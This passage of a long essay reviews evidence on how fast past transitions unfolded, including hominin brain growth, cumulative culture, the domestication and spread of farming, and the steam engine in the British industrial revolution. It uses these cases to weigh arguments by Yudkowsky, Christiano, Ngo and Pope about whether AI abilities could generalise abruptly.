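*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls. Average brain size changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. At 25 years per generation, the two periods of growth lasted about 20,000 and 28,000 generations.

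Researchers have long disagreed about whether brains grew in steps. Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that each species stayed much the same while it existed, and that average brain size rose because larger-brained species did better. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 285 skulls, using a statistical model that separated change over time within each species from differences between species, and allowed for body size and shared ancestry. It found that brains grew within species, and that the appearance of new species did not explain the increase. Growth was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. An earlier analysis that Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite attributed 64 to 88 percent of the increase to change within lineages, depending on how many species one recognizes.

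Püschel and colleagues had no body weight for 184 of their skulls, so they drew weights at random from a plausible range for each species and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The main result held throughout. However, the random weights weaken another finding, that brain and body size were unrelated within species, because they would hide such a relationship.

It is harder to say whether the growth was smooth. Gingerich averaged all the skulls from each 100,000 years without adjusting for body size, so the flat periods he found could hide growth within individual species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also finds long periods without change, and argues that social competition within species should have produced a smoother rise. If that is right, the long periods without change count against the later links in Yudkowsky's chain.

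Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether selection steadily favored bigger brains. They tested six models of evolution against the shapes of 87 skulls. For the main change in the braincase in the lineage leading to modern humans, a random walk received 96 percent of the statistical support and steady directional selection less than 4 percent. But they divided that lineage into only six groups, from early *Homo* to living people. With so few points, a random walk can produce the same pattern as all but the strongest trends. In the Neanderthal lineage, leaving out or merging a group changed which model fit best.

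Yudkowsky claimed that natural selection did not speed up in the human line, and Gingerich's figures support him. Brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost exactly the median of 814 measurements from field studies of living species. Over 3.2 million years, it grew by about 13.3 standard deviations. If every generation had changed by the typical amount in the same direction, this growth would have taken 88 generations, or about 2,200 years. It took over a thousand times as long because most of the changes canceled out.

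The growth was unusual mainly in how long it continued. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 fossil sequences in which a steady trend best described only 5 percent, possibly because most trends last less than about 10,000 years, too briefly for fossils to reveal them. Each of Gingerich's two periods of growth lasted at least fifty times as long.

### Two million years of simple tools

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, so toolmaking began well before most of the growth in brain size. In cumulative culture, people add to what earlier generations knew until they can make things that nobody could invent alone. Chimpanzees also pass on skills, sometimes by teaching, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that they have built up tools of more than three parts.

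To find out when cumulative culture began, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools from different periods. They compared the counts with what is possible without cumulative culture, which they estimated from the tools of other primates and from experiments. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), the experiments involved beginners and random chipping, and together with the primate tools they set a limit of about six steps. Tools made before 1.8 million years ago took one to six steps, those made between then and 600,000 years ago took four to seven, and later ones took five to 18.

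This is good evidence that people were building on inherited knowledge by 600,000 years ago, but weaker evidence that they began then. Most wooden tools have rotted away, and the highest count in a period depends partly on how many tools survive from it.

Before then, people kept their knowledge without adding much to it. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, simple flakes struck from a stone core. The earliest site is about 2.9 million years old. The researchers found no gap in the dates long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make the tools.

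Better teaching may have allowed knowledge to build up. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) took 103 skills and practices, from making hand-axes to burying the dead, and judged the simplest way a learner could have acquired each one. They concluded that people were openly explaining things to learners by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and words, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was critical for modern language. Their judgments, scored on a five-point scale, are informed opinions. They changed about 12 percent of the scores after consulting specialists, mostly by one point.

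### Was there a human revolution?

Many archaeologists used to place the decisive change much later. According to their account, as summarized in *Expanding the causal menu*, modern behavior appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. The evidence included cave paintings, carvings, ornaments and elaborate burials. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will*, Jared Diamond and Yuval Harari popularized the idea.

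In 2000, the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in *The Revolution That Wasn't*. They argued that people had gradually developed these skills in Africa, long before bringing them to Europe. Several African finds are indeed much older than 50,000 years. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes pigments and pierced shells from about 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from about 80,000 years ago. According to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, Neanderthals also left pigments, beads and burials, so these cannot mark a change unique to our species.

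In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed Africa region by region and found that new practices appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different lengths of time. They reject both a sudden revolution and a gradual build-up across the continent. No complete "modern" package appeared at any one moment, and the pattern did not follow any simple change in the brain. They give a large role to population size and contact between populations, and argue that it took many millennia for people to become numerous and connected enough for culture to accumulate as it does today.

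This finding and Paige and Perreault's date of 600,000 years ago can both be right, because the two studies apply different tests. Paige and Perreault looked for individual tools too complex for one person to invent, while Scerri and Will looked for whole cultures that kept accumulating skills. People could meet the first test long before the second.

Symbolic objects did become more common after 45,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico cite an analysis that found better preservation could not explain the increase. The old account was wrong because it treated the time skills took to spread as the time they took to develop. If people brought skills to Europe that had taken tens of thousands of years to develop elsewhere, the objects they left in European caves would still look like evidence of a revolution.

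### Culture as a feedback loop

Culture accumulates in a cycle, because knowledge helps people acquire and keep more knowledge. Useful skills make it worthwhile to learn and teach well, and better teaching preserves more skills for the next learners to improve. Key describes a slower, connected cycle in which tools help some people survive, those people pass on hands and brains suited to using tools, and their descendants can make and use better tools. Each step of this genetic cycle takes a human generation, while a step of the cultural cycle takes as long as learning a skill and teaching it to someone else, which can be much shorter.

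Small improvements in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. Suppose each person teaches a skill to one other person, who learns it correctly with probability *p*. On average, the first mistake comes at copy number 1/(1 − *p*). At 90 percent accuracy that is the tenth copy, at 95 percent the twentieth, and at 99 percent the hundredth. A skill also lasts longer when each teacher passes it to several people, which is one reason why larger and better-connected groups can keep more skills.

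Even so, the early gains were tiny. The number of steps needed to make the most complex stone tools rose from seven to 18 in about 600,000 years, or 24,000 generations. That is an average of one extra step about every 55,000 years, or 2,200 generations. Stone tools are only a part of culture, but on this measure a cycle with a short step time produced almost no noticeable change.

### Christiano's reply

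In 2018 Paul Christiano argued that the gap between humans and chimpanzees reflects a change in what natural selection favored. *Changing selection pressures argument*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, traces the argument to Christiano's blog post and its name to Richard Ngo, who discussed it in 2020. Christiano reasoned that chimpanzees are poor at science and at accumulating culture because selection had hardly favored those abilities in their ancestors. Selection favors whatever helps individuals have surviving offspring now, and it cannot favor a skill for its benefit to distant descendants. Sharing knowledge may also benefit the group far more than the individual who shares it. Once these abilities began to help individuals have surviving offspring, they improved quickly. If selection had favored them all along, progress would have been much smoother.

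In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo answered that chimpanzees might lack advanced culture for other reasons. Culture may bring little benefit until a species has a good memory and strong social skills. If so, its value would rise abruptly at that point, whatever selection had favored before. Or culture may require complex mental abilities that take a long time to evolve. Christiano's argument fits best if culture would have been useful to chimpanzees but selection did not favor it, perhaps because language needs both a speaker and a listener who can trust the speaker. Ngo gave this a 45 percent chance of being the main explanation. He doubted that the obstacle was insurmountable, because many animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives.

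A direct test would be to breed chimpanzees for cultural skills. Ngo found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong selection would succeed. Gingerich's figures make this more plausible, since typical changes, if all in one direction, could add up to all the growth of the human brain in 88 generations. But typical changes include random ones, and breeders might run out of useful variation long before then.

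*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) offers some support for Christiano. In its mathematical model, brains reach human size without direct selection for brain size, because brain size is genetically linked to the development of egg follicles in the ovary. But the model cannot explain how culture started, because the link arises only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and something like cumulative culture.

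### Pope's reply

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that humans removed a bottleneck on passing knowledge between generations. (A "sharp left turn" is a supposed moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general.) Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only genes reliably pass to the next generation, and they change slowly. Once people could hand on part of what they had learned, knowledge could grow far faster than genes could change, even if individual brains improved only gradually.

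Under the heading *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than genes. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment to the genes. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope concludes that the human case is evidence about AI only if AI development has a similar bottleneck, and he thinks it does not.

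The mechanism is convincing, but Pope chose the figure of one ten-thousandth for illustration, and treating an adjustment in a brain as equal to a genetic change is little more than a guess. The archaeological evidence suggests that the bottleneck opened very slowly. Toolmakers passed on their skills for more than two million years before their tools clearly became too complex for one person to invent, so being able to hand on knowledge was not enough. How accurately people copied, and how many others they could learn from, probably mattered as much.

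Another objection is that general reasoning and cumulative culture seem to have arisen at about the same time, which would be a strange coincidence if culture alone caused the change. The dates roughly agree. Gingerich's second period of brain growth began about 700,000 years ago, and Paige and Perreault's complex tools appeared about 100,000 years later. Püschel and colleagues say the accelerating growth they found fits a feedback between brains and culture, technology or language. If so, the two developed together, and it makes little sense to ask which one caused the change.

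### What one case can show

The human case shows that an ape lineage can produce a civilization within a few million years, but we cannot infer from it how often this happens. Yudkowsky himself noted that he had a "sample size of one". The sample is also not random, since only a species that had made the transition could ask about it.

Choosing between the explanations is also difficult, because Yudkowsky's cascade, Christiano's change in selection and Pope's bottleneck all predict a long period of slow change followed by a rapid growth of knowledge. They differ about what would have happened under other conditions, for example if selection had favored culture in apes ten million years ago, which we cannot determine from fossils.

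However, some of the early steps happened more than once. Brains grew within several hominin species, including Neanderthals, who left no civilization. In Africa, different populations took up ornaments, pigments and new tools at different times, and often these did not last. Larger brains and inventive people therefore did not reliably or quickly lead to a steady accumulation of culture. The later steps are easier to study because people in several parts of the world took up farming independently.

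## The domestication of crops and the spread of farming

The rise of farming had a development time, which is how long people in some regions took to turn wild plants into crops, and a spread time, which is how long farming then took to reach places where those plants had never grown wild. The best evidence for both comes from southwest Asia, where people domesticated barley and two kinds of wheat, emmer and einkorn, and from Europe, which those crops reached later.

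### How harvesting changes a cereal

When the ear of a wild cereal ripens, it shatters into spikelets, small arrow-shaped units that hold the grain. They drop to the ground and burrow into the soil, out of reach of ants and rodents. The ear of a domestic cereal stays whole until somebody threshes it. This suits a farmer, but a wild plant that kept its seeds on the stalk would leave few descendants. Very few genes control the difference. In barley, a mutation in either of two genes stops the ear from shattering. Emmer carries two copies of one of these genes, and both must be mutated for the whole ear to hold together.

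Harvesting can favor the mutants without anyone intending it. When people cut ripe wheat with sickles, some grain from the shattering plants has already fallen, so the grain they carry home contains a higher proportion of mutants than the field did. If they sow it on fresh ground, where there is no fallen seed to sprout, the next crop contains more mutants too. Other methods of harvesting do not have this effect. Grain cut while still green has not begun to fall, so people collect both types equally well, and people who beat ripe ears over a basket collect mostly the shattering type.

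Each round of this process takes a year, and its speed depends on how much grain falls. The invented example below starts with one mutant per million plants and assumes that harvesters collect all of the mutants' grain but only part of the other plants' grain.

| Share of shattering plants' grain collected | Years until 99 percent of plants are mutants |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 |
| 90 percent | 175 |
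| 99 percent | 1,830 |
| 99.5 percent | 3,670 |

In 1990, Hillman and Davies reported field experiments in which they harvested wild wheats and barley by simple methods and measured the advantage of the non-shattering type. They concluded that people could have domesticated einkorn in 20 to 200 years, according to *When half is more than the whole* (Peleg, Abbo and Gopher, 2022).

*Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat Supports a Dynamic Model* (Civáň, Ivaničová and Brown, 2013) describes how the first large genetic comparison of wild and cultivated einkorn pointed to one small area of southeast Turkey, which encouraged the idea that a single group of people had domesticated it within a few generations. Computer simulations then showed that the method used to draw the family trees could not distinguish a crop with one origin from one with several. Civáň and colleagues examined 227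 samples of emmer and related wheats and found that domestic emmer shares ancestry with wild populations from every part of its natural range. They think early cultivators gathered seed from many places and grew it in mixed stands, where the plants crossed. If they are right, emmer was not domesticated in any single village.

### Thousands of years of wild ears

Fire sometimes preserves spikelets by charring them. A spikelet that fell naturally has a smooth scar where it broke off, while threshing leaves a rough one, so archaeologists can count the two types at sites of different ages. Tanno and Willcox (2006), in *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, found that non-shattering wheat appeared about 9,500 years ago and that shattering wheat was still common in fields 2,000 years later. Civáň and colleagues dated the first non-shattering emmer to about 10,000 years ago and estimated that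 the domestic traits rose over some 3,000 years.

In the invented example, a change that slow would mean that harvesters lost less than 1 percent of the wild-type grain, which is hard to believe if they were cutting ripe wheat. Early cultivators probably often harvested their grain before it was ripe, let fallen seed regrow or added seed from wild stands. Any of these practices would have weakened the selection.

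Larger grain appeared before non-shattering ears. Archaeologists have found it at many sites dating from about 9700 to 8700 BCE, whereas non-shattering ears became dominant only between about 7500 and 6300 BCE. Many researchers took the larger grain as the first genetic effect of farming. They reasoned that tilling buries seeds more deeply and large seeds are better at pushing up through the soil.

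In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at two sites 25 kilometers apart in southern Jordan. They examined 80 samples of plant remains, measured 228 barley grains and analyzed the carbon in 143 grains of barley and wheat. A plant with plenty of water takes up less of the heavier form of carbon, so a higher value in the last row of the table means wetter conditions. In modern barley, the value is above 18 when the plant has enough water and below 17 when it has too little.

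| | Sharara | El-Hemmeh, early | El-Hemmeh, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (BCE) | 9250–9200 | 9400–8700 | 7500–7000 |
| Ears of barley and emmer | Wild | Wild | Mostly domestic |
| Average barley grain, breadth × thickness (mm) | 1.91 × 1.25 | 2.40 × 1.64 | 2.47 × 1.77 |
| Average water score for barley | 17.0 | 15.9 | 16.8 |

At el-Hemmeh, barley grains were almost as large when the ears were still wild as they were well over a thousand years later, when the ears were domestic. The weeds in the early samples were typical of undisturbed ground, so tilling does not explain the large early grains. Larger grains at the site had generally grown in wetter conditions, and water accounted for about a quarter of the variation in size. The same genes can produce a bigger grain in a better season, which biologists call developmental plasticity. But barley at another site, Sharara, grew in wetter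 conditions and had smaller grains, so the two populations must also have differed genetically.

Whitlam and colleagues suggest that larger grain from better-watered plants encouraged people to rely more on cereals, that non-shattering ears then evolved, and that selection for larger grain came last. The Jordanian evidence supports the first part of this sequence much better than the rest. If they are right, large grain is a poor sign that domestication had begun, and domestication seems slow partly because its start has been dated too early. The evidence from El-Hemmeh comes from two periods of settlement about 1,200 years apart, so the change in the ears could have taken most of that time or only a small part of it.

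### The dispute over mixed remains

Peleg and colleagues doubt that the counts of scars show a slow process. When only one of emmer's two gene copies fails, the upper part of the ear shatters and the lower part holds, so a single ear can leave both smooth and rough scars. An early harvest would collect both parts, and a late one mostly the lower part. The proportions of smooth and rough scars could therefore change from year to year with the weather or the harvest date. After a heatwave in April 2021, the researchers saw large stands of half-shattered wild emmer on Mount Gilboa in Israel. Such plants can survive in the wild, and people looking for seed might have noticed and deliberately chosen them.

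Peleg and colleagues also point to peas, lentils and other legumes, whose wild seeds mostly lie dormant after sowing and so would give a farmer a poor return. They argue that people must have found a mutant that sprouted readily before legumes were worth growing, and that cereals, which belonged to the same group of early crops, probably changed quickly too. The argument is reasonable for legumes but weak for cereals, because wild cereals give a useful harvest without any mutation.

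The Jordanian remains resolve part of the objection about scars. For emmer, Whitlam and colleagues used a stricter test that examines the scar from the side, where it is flat in wild emmer and lifted in domestic emmer. They found no lifted scars at either early settlement. Barley had a few rough scars, but so does modern wild barley, at around 10 percent. Both crops were therefore wild at the start of the sequence and mostly domestic at the end. Peleg and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to the period in between, and it is a good reason to distrust any exact percentage from that time. But harvest dates would raise the figures at some sites and lower them at others, so they do not easily explain a rise that continued across the region for thousands of years. If half-shattering wheat was common for much of that time, domestication was still slow, but because the second mutation took so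 long to spread.

Some later crops changed faster than earlier ones. In *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) measure how quickly seed size changed over the course of domestication. Rye, which began as a weed in fields of other cereals, changed faster than plants that foragers had domesticated around their camps, such as squash. Fuller and colleagues think this was probably because farmers selected rye consciously. People who already had crops knew what a crop could be, so the first domestications made later ones easier.

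People and their crops also form a feedback loop. *Human-Plant Coevolution* (Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues, 2022) presents a computer model in which plants allow the land to support more people, who in turn increase the number of plants. Each population also favors traits in the other that strengthen the relationship. Under some conditions, both populations grow far beyond their earlier numbers. But the model produces many different histories, so we can't tell from the feedback alone whether farming would develop quickly.

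### The wave of advance

Farming spread into Europe at a fairly steady pace. The standard explanation is a "wave of advance", in which farming families multiply and their children settle a little farther out. The wave's speed depends on how fast people reproduce and how far they move.

Beyond the settled area, farmers become rarer with distance. Suppose their density falls by a small fraction λ with each kilometer. Births raise the density at any given spot by a fraction *a* each year. Movement raises it by *D*λ², where *D* measures how quickly people scatter, because more people arrive from the crowded side than leave for it. If the whole pattern moves outwards at speed *v*, the density at that spot must rise by λ*v* a year. So λ*v* = *a* + *D*λ², which gives:

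*v* = *a*/λ + *D*λ

A population that starts in one area and expands into empty land settles at the lowest speed this equation allows, which is 2√(*aD*). If *m* is the average squared distance people move in a generation and *T* is the length of a generation, then *D* = *m*/4*T* and the speed is √(*am*/*T*). This is slightly too fast, because children stay with their parents for years before they move. Allowing for the delay gives:

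*v* = √(*am*/*T*) / (1 + *aT*/2)

Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, took the values for the formula from records of farming and other preindustrial peoples. Growth was 2.9 to 3.5 percent a year, *m* was 900 to 2,200 square kilometers and a generation was 29 to 35 years. With middle values of 3.2 percent, 1,550 square kilometers and 32 years, the top of the formula is 1.24 and the bottom is 1.51, so the wave moves at about 0.8 kilometers a year. The full ranges give speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 kilometers a year.

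Pinhasi and colleagues measured how fast farming spread by comparing the dates of 735 early farming sites with their distances from possible starting points in the Near East. They found that it advanced 0.6 to 1.3 kilometers a year. At that rate, farming would have taken 1,700 to 3,800 years to cover the roughly 2,250 kilometers from Istanbul to Paris. It took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, to get from the Near East to northwest Europe.

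Farming spread at a steady rate on average, but with long halts. Farmers had reached Cyprus by about 8200 BCE but took almost another thousand years to reach Crete, even though people in the region regularly used boats. Pinhasi and colleagues called this delay a puzzle.

### Migration or adoption

The predicted and measured speeds agree well, but this does not prove that farmers migrated, because foragers could also have learned farming from their neighbors. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*, calculated the speeds that each process could produce. Migration alone gave 0.68 to 1.48 kilometers a year, adoption alone gave 0.03 to 0.66, and the two together gave up to 3.04. Many mixtures of the two could therefore produce a speed of about one kilometer a year.

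Herding spread faster than this in southern Africa. *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* (Jerardino, Fort and colleagues, 2014) estimates a speed of about 2.4 kilometers a year, with a range of 1.4 to 3.1 depending on the route, based on dates for early domestic animals, mostly sheep, from Namibia, Botswana, Lesotho and South Africa. It concludes that most of the spread came from foragers acquiring animals and learning to herd them. Fast adoption is plausible because sheep can be walked to a new owner, and foragers could keep a few without giving up hunting and gathering. But the estimate rests on only 17 dates from 13 sites, and the range has an 80 percent confidence level instead of the usual 95.

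Slow speeds are even harder to interpret. In 2015, Fort attributed the slow spread of farming in northern Europe, the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea to adoption. In *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, Fort, Pareta and Sørensen (2018) found that farming had crossed Scandinavia at only 0.44 to 0.66 kilometers a year, yet concluded that migration was the main cause. They estimated population growth from Scandinavian archaeological dates, while the earlier work had used growth rates from recent farming peoples. The cause inferred from a slow spread therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate of population growth.

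DNA from ancient skeletons is more direct evidence of who moved. Fort and colleagues describe how opinion among geneticists changed twice. Early studies of blood groups and other proteins supported migration, but later studies of DNA from living Europeans supported adoption. Ancient DNA then shifted opinion back to migration, because early farmers in Germany, Hungary and Spain had more than 90 percent Anatolian ancestry. The studies of living people were misleading because later migrations had changed the European population. Early farmers in Scandinavia had more forager ancestry than those in central Europe, though most of their ancestors were farmers.

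In Europe, farming spread mainly by migration in most of the places geneticists have sampled, though foragers often joined the newcomers. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) models what happened to the foragers in Denmark, Japan and the Iberian Peninsula. It estimates that there were initially about 14 farmers for every 100 foragers in Denmark and Japan, and 13 in Iberia. The harm to the forager population became noticeable at around that ratio, between 10 and 20 farmers for every 100 foragers.

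### How suddenly farming arrived in one place

Farming took millennia to spread across Europe, but it could transform a single valley within a few generations. At one kilometer a year, it would cross a territory 30 kilometers wide in 30 years. If the newcomers' population grew by 3.2 percent a year, it would increase almost sevenfold in 60 years, so a child who saw the first farming families arrive could be living among many farming villages in old age. In the standard model, where growth slows as land fills up, the farming population would go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual size in about 140 years.

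Dated remains show local changes of roughly this length. In Britain and Ireland, the number of radiocarbon dates rises sharply between about 4000 and 3850 BCE, when the first cereals arrive. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that population growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming. The rise lasted longer in the central Mediterranean, where, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, the population began to climb when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years later.

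### Did farmers multiply faster than foragers?

Despite these local booms, farming may have had no effect on the long-term rate of population growth. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) used 7,900 radiocarbon dates to estimate how fast the population of Wyoming and Colorado grew between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. The method assumes that more people leave more datable remains. The foragers there grew in number by 0.041 percent a year, doubling in about 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate.

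Growth this slow requires births and deaths to match almost exactly. Using survival rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculated that 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04 percent a year. An increase to just 4.15 births would double that rate. If births in the Levant more than doubled, as the cemetery evidence suggests, deaths must soon have risen almost as much.

The equal averages may hide very different histories. Growth of 0.04 percent a year multiplies a population by about 7.4 in 5,000 years. Growth of 1 percent a year for two centuries, followed by 4,800 years with no growth, would produce about the same increase. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that farming brought major population growth to Europe, but collapses followed in many regions.

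*Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) shows that radiocarbon dates would also miss many booms among foragers. Several foraging peoples studied in the twentieth century grew by 1 to 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, 100 people would become billions in under 2,000 years, so such growth must usually have ended in a crash. Tax records show that the Sámi people of northern Scandinavia went through such cycles in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, growing by 1 to 3 percent a year between steep declines. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population with similar booms and crashes, drew 5,000 dates from it and found that the dates revealed only its long-term average size. They argue that this average depends on how much food the environment provides.

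Zahid and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that neither group kept up rapid growth for thousands of years. It is much weaker evidence that farming made no difference, because farming can raise the number of people a region supports without permanently raising its population growth rate.

### From stored grain to writing

The usual explanation of how farming led to writing is that farmers who grow more than they eat can support people who do other work, such as potters, priests and officials. Once officials collect grain and hand it out, they need a way to keep track of it.

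In southwest Asia, this sequence took about six thousand years. People at Dhra' in Jordan built granaries by about 9300 BCE, when their cereals were still wild. Domestic cereals were common by 7500 BCE and pottery by about 6500 BCE. The first large cities, such as Uruk in southern Iraq, grew up in the fourth millennium BCE. Writing appeared there in about 3300 BCE, and most of the earliest tablets record goods such as grain, beer and livestock. One widely copied text lists officials and occupations, so specialists were well established by then. Farming reached Britain in about 4000 BCE, before writing existed anywhere.

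In about 9500 BCE, people who lived on wild food carved and raised stone pillars weighing several tons at Göbekli Tepe in southeast Turkey. They could evidently support large building projects before they had domestic crops.

Farming arose independently in many regions, so we can also ask how often writing followed. The dates below are rounded, and specialists disagree by a thousand years or more about many of the earlier ones.

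| Region | Domestic crops by about | Writing by about | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | 7500 BCE | 3300 BCE | 4,200 |
| China | 6000 BCE | 1250 BCE | 4,750 |
| Mexico and Central America | 7000 BCE | 500 BCE | 6,500 |
| Andes | 6000 BCE | None before European contact | |
| New Guinea | 5000 BCE | None before European contact | |
| Eastern North America | 3000 BCE | None before European contact | |

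Farming probably made writing more likely, since no foraging society is known to have invented a full writing system. But it did not make writing inevitable, or even likely within any given few thousand years. The Inca ran an empire with records kept on knotted cords, and farmers in New Guinea went without cities or states for thousands of years. Farming began later in eastern North America, so there was less time for writing to develop there. The three gaps in the table are a misleading guide to the usual wait, because they leave out every region where writing never developed.

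### Was it a revolution?

The archaeologist Gordon Childe introduced the term "Neolithic Revolution" in the 1930s, comparing the rise of farming to the industrial revolution. Radiocarbon dating did not exist until the late 1940s, so he had no reliable way to measure how long the change had taken.

Hanson's comparison with the earlier economy's doubling time doesn't clearly show that the transition to farming was sudden. His doubling time of 250,000 years for foragers is an average over a very long period. If the forager population after the last ice age doubled every 1,700 years, as Zahid and colleagues estimate, a transition of 3,000 years lasted almost two doublings and was not sudden. Population is only a rough substitute for the size of an economy, but the two doubling times are too far apart for that to matter much.

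Graeber and Wengrow's objection to the word "revolution" therefore holds for southwest Asia, where the change looks sudden mainly because we are looking back from so long afterwards. But the word suits many of the places that farming reached later. In Denmark in about 4000 BCE, foragers could have seen strangers arrive with cattle and seed grain and clear the woods, and within a few generations the newcomers could have outnumbered the local people.

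## The industrial revolution in Britain

The industrial revolution, the model for Childe's farming revolution, took place in Britain between about 1760 and 1850. Machines took over cotton spinning, and steam engines, which had mostly drained mines, began to drive factories and pull trains. Economic historians disagree about the word "revolution" here too. Those who study single industries find changes that happened within a working life, while most who estimate national output find a slow acceleration, which may have begun as early as 1600.

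### Coal, iron and engines

By 1700, English miners had dug out many of the coal seams near the surface, and water flooded the deeper ones. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built a steam engine that pumped water out of a mine near Dudley in the English Midlands. The engine burned a lot of coal, but this hardly mattered at a mine, which had plenty of coal too small to sell. Deeper mines kept coal cheap, which made it worthwhile to use engines and furnaces elsewhere.

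Iron was part of the same loop, because engines helped to produce the coal and iron that went into more engines. In 1709 Abraham Darby began smelting iron with coke, which is made from coal, instead of with charcoal. His family's ironworks later cast cylinders for Newcomen engines, and from the 1770s steam engines blew air into iron furnaces. Mines moved coal in wagons on rails, and the first locomotives ran on this kind of track. Builders could put up an engine in months, but decades passed between major improvements to the design.

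Coal was already important before the first steam engine. The table gives the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales, as reproduced in *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021). A petajoule is roughly the energy in 36,000 tonnes of coal.

| | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All energy (petajoules) | 65 | 169 | 231 | 517 | 1,835 |
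| Coal (petajoules) | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Coal's share | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Most of this coal provided heat for homes, kilns and furnaces. Britain's steam engines had a combined 35,000 horsepower in 1800. If they all ran for 4,000 hours that year and used 20 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, they burned about 1.3 million tonnes, less than a tenth of the total. Apart from draining the mines, engines contributed little to the early growth in coal output.

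### From mine pump to locomotive

Newcomen's engine let steam into a cylinder under a piston and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. But the water also cooled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it.

In 1765 James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, realized that steam could condense in a separate vessel while the engine's cylinder stayed hot. He patented the idea in 1769, but his first commercial engines did not run until 1776. Steam leaked past the piston because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately until the ironmaster John Wilkinson adapted his method of boring cannon.

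These engines still only moved a beam up and down, which suited pumps. Some factory owners used an engine to lift water onto a waterwheel, which turned their machines. Watt patented a gear for turning a shaft directly in 1781, and cotton mills began to use his rotary engines a few years later. But water power remained cheaper for many purposes, and according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), steam did not catch up with it in Britain until 1830.

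High-pressure steam pushes the piston directly instead of relying on atmospheric pressure, so a much smaller engine can do the same work. Watt thought it too dangerous, and his patent discouraged rivals until it expired in 1800. In 1804 Richard Trevithick's high-pressure locomotive pulled ten tons of iron along a track in South Wales, but its weight broke the rails. Cornish tin mines, which paid very high prices for coal, adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Boilers were another obstacle, and the engines were not profitable in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

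Crafts's figures for coal use show how much the engines improved. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes good coal.

| Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | Share of the coal's energy turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, before Watt | 30 | 0.7% |
| Watt | 12.5 | 1.7% |
| High pressure, mid-nineteenth century | 5 | 4% |
| Very high pressure, early twentieth century | 2 | 11% |

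The first major railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, including all the main routes. Steamboats carried passengers on the River Clyde from 1812, but on an ocean voyage the coal took up space that a sailing ship could fill with cargo. Sailing ships therefore carried most long-distance trade until steam engines became more efficient in the 1860s. On farms, heavy engines damaged the soil, and horses were still pulling plows two centuries after Newcomen's steam engine.

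The first major railway came 118 years after the first mine pump, but the main network took only about twenty more years to build. Development was slow partly because engine makers depended on other trades for accurate cylinders, safe boilers and strong rails.

### Cotton spinning

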